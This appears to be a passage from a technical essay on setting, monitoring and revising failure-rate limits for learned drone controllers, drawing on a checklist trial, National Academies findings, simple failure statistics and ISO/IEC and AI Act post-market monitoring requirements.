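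Three people tried the SAFE-RL list on their own projects, two of which involved small drones. One item on the list is whether the system can detect conditions outside its training. The first drone developer described a measure of how far new observations lie from the training data, with alarms at predefined thresholds. The second had no complete answer and assumed that some kind of detection was already on board. A high success rate could have hidden this gap. But SAFE-RL contains no numerical limits, so the first developer still has to justify the alarm thresholds. All three users had helped to develop or refine the list, so the trial is weak evidence of how well it works for others.

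The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off among the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system. The drone's maker might find a second position sensor cheaper than training the controller to cope with a bad signal. This trade-off is a sensible way to divide the work between components, but it cannot justify the target for the whole drone, because expensive data would then be a reason to expose the public to more risk.

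The report concludes that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions and their statistical assumptions discount rare events. It calls for verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. This supports setting a maximum failure rate for the drone in each kind of condition, as well as the overall target.

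### Revising the limit after deployment

Some assumptions can be checked only in use. The National Academies give the example of a detector that should raise an alarm when it encounters something new. Engineers can test it on new objects they have thought of, but they cannot know beforehand whether these resemble the ones it will encounter. The same is true of the drone's unfamiliar bridges.

Counting failures is a slow way to discover that a drone fails more often than its target allows. In 2,000 missions, a drone exactly at the target would fail twice on average. If the operator investigated after six failures, the chance of a false alarm would be only about 2%, but a drone failing at three times the target rate would still have a 45% chance of fewer than six failures. The operator should therefore investigate every collision separately and also monitor quantities that change sooner, such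 as drift, motor effort and gust speed.

The share of unfamiliar missions is easier to check. If 160 of the first 2,000 missions took place in unfamiliar conditions, the share would be 8%, which is probably not above the planned 5% by chance. The failure limit would then fall to about 0.68%, and the maker would need 443 missions without a failure to show that the system meets it. Until the maker provided this evidence, the operator would have to turn down some of the unfamiliar work.

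New data can also justify a looser limit. If the share turned out to be 3%, the operator could raise the limit to 1.7%, provided it expected the share to stay at 3%. It should still ask whether a looser limit is needed, because if the controller already fails in less than 1% of these missions, the operator has no reason to accept a worse one.

The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to keep collecting data that represent actual use and to check those data against the thresholds from the original tests. How often they do so depends on the risk. For systems under the AI Act, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

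Operating data on failures apply only to the controller that produced them. If the maker retrains the drone to withstand 16.8 m/s, the operator can keep what it has learned about wind, bridges and pilots. But it has to measure the failure rate again for the new controller, and the first flights should be in mild weather with a pilot ready to take over.
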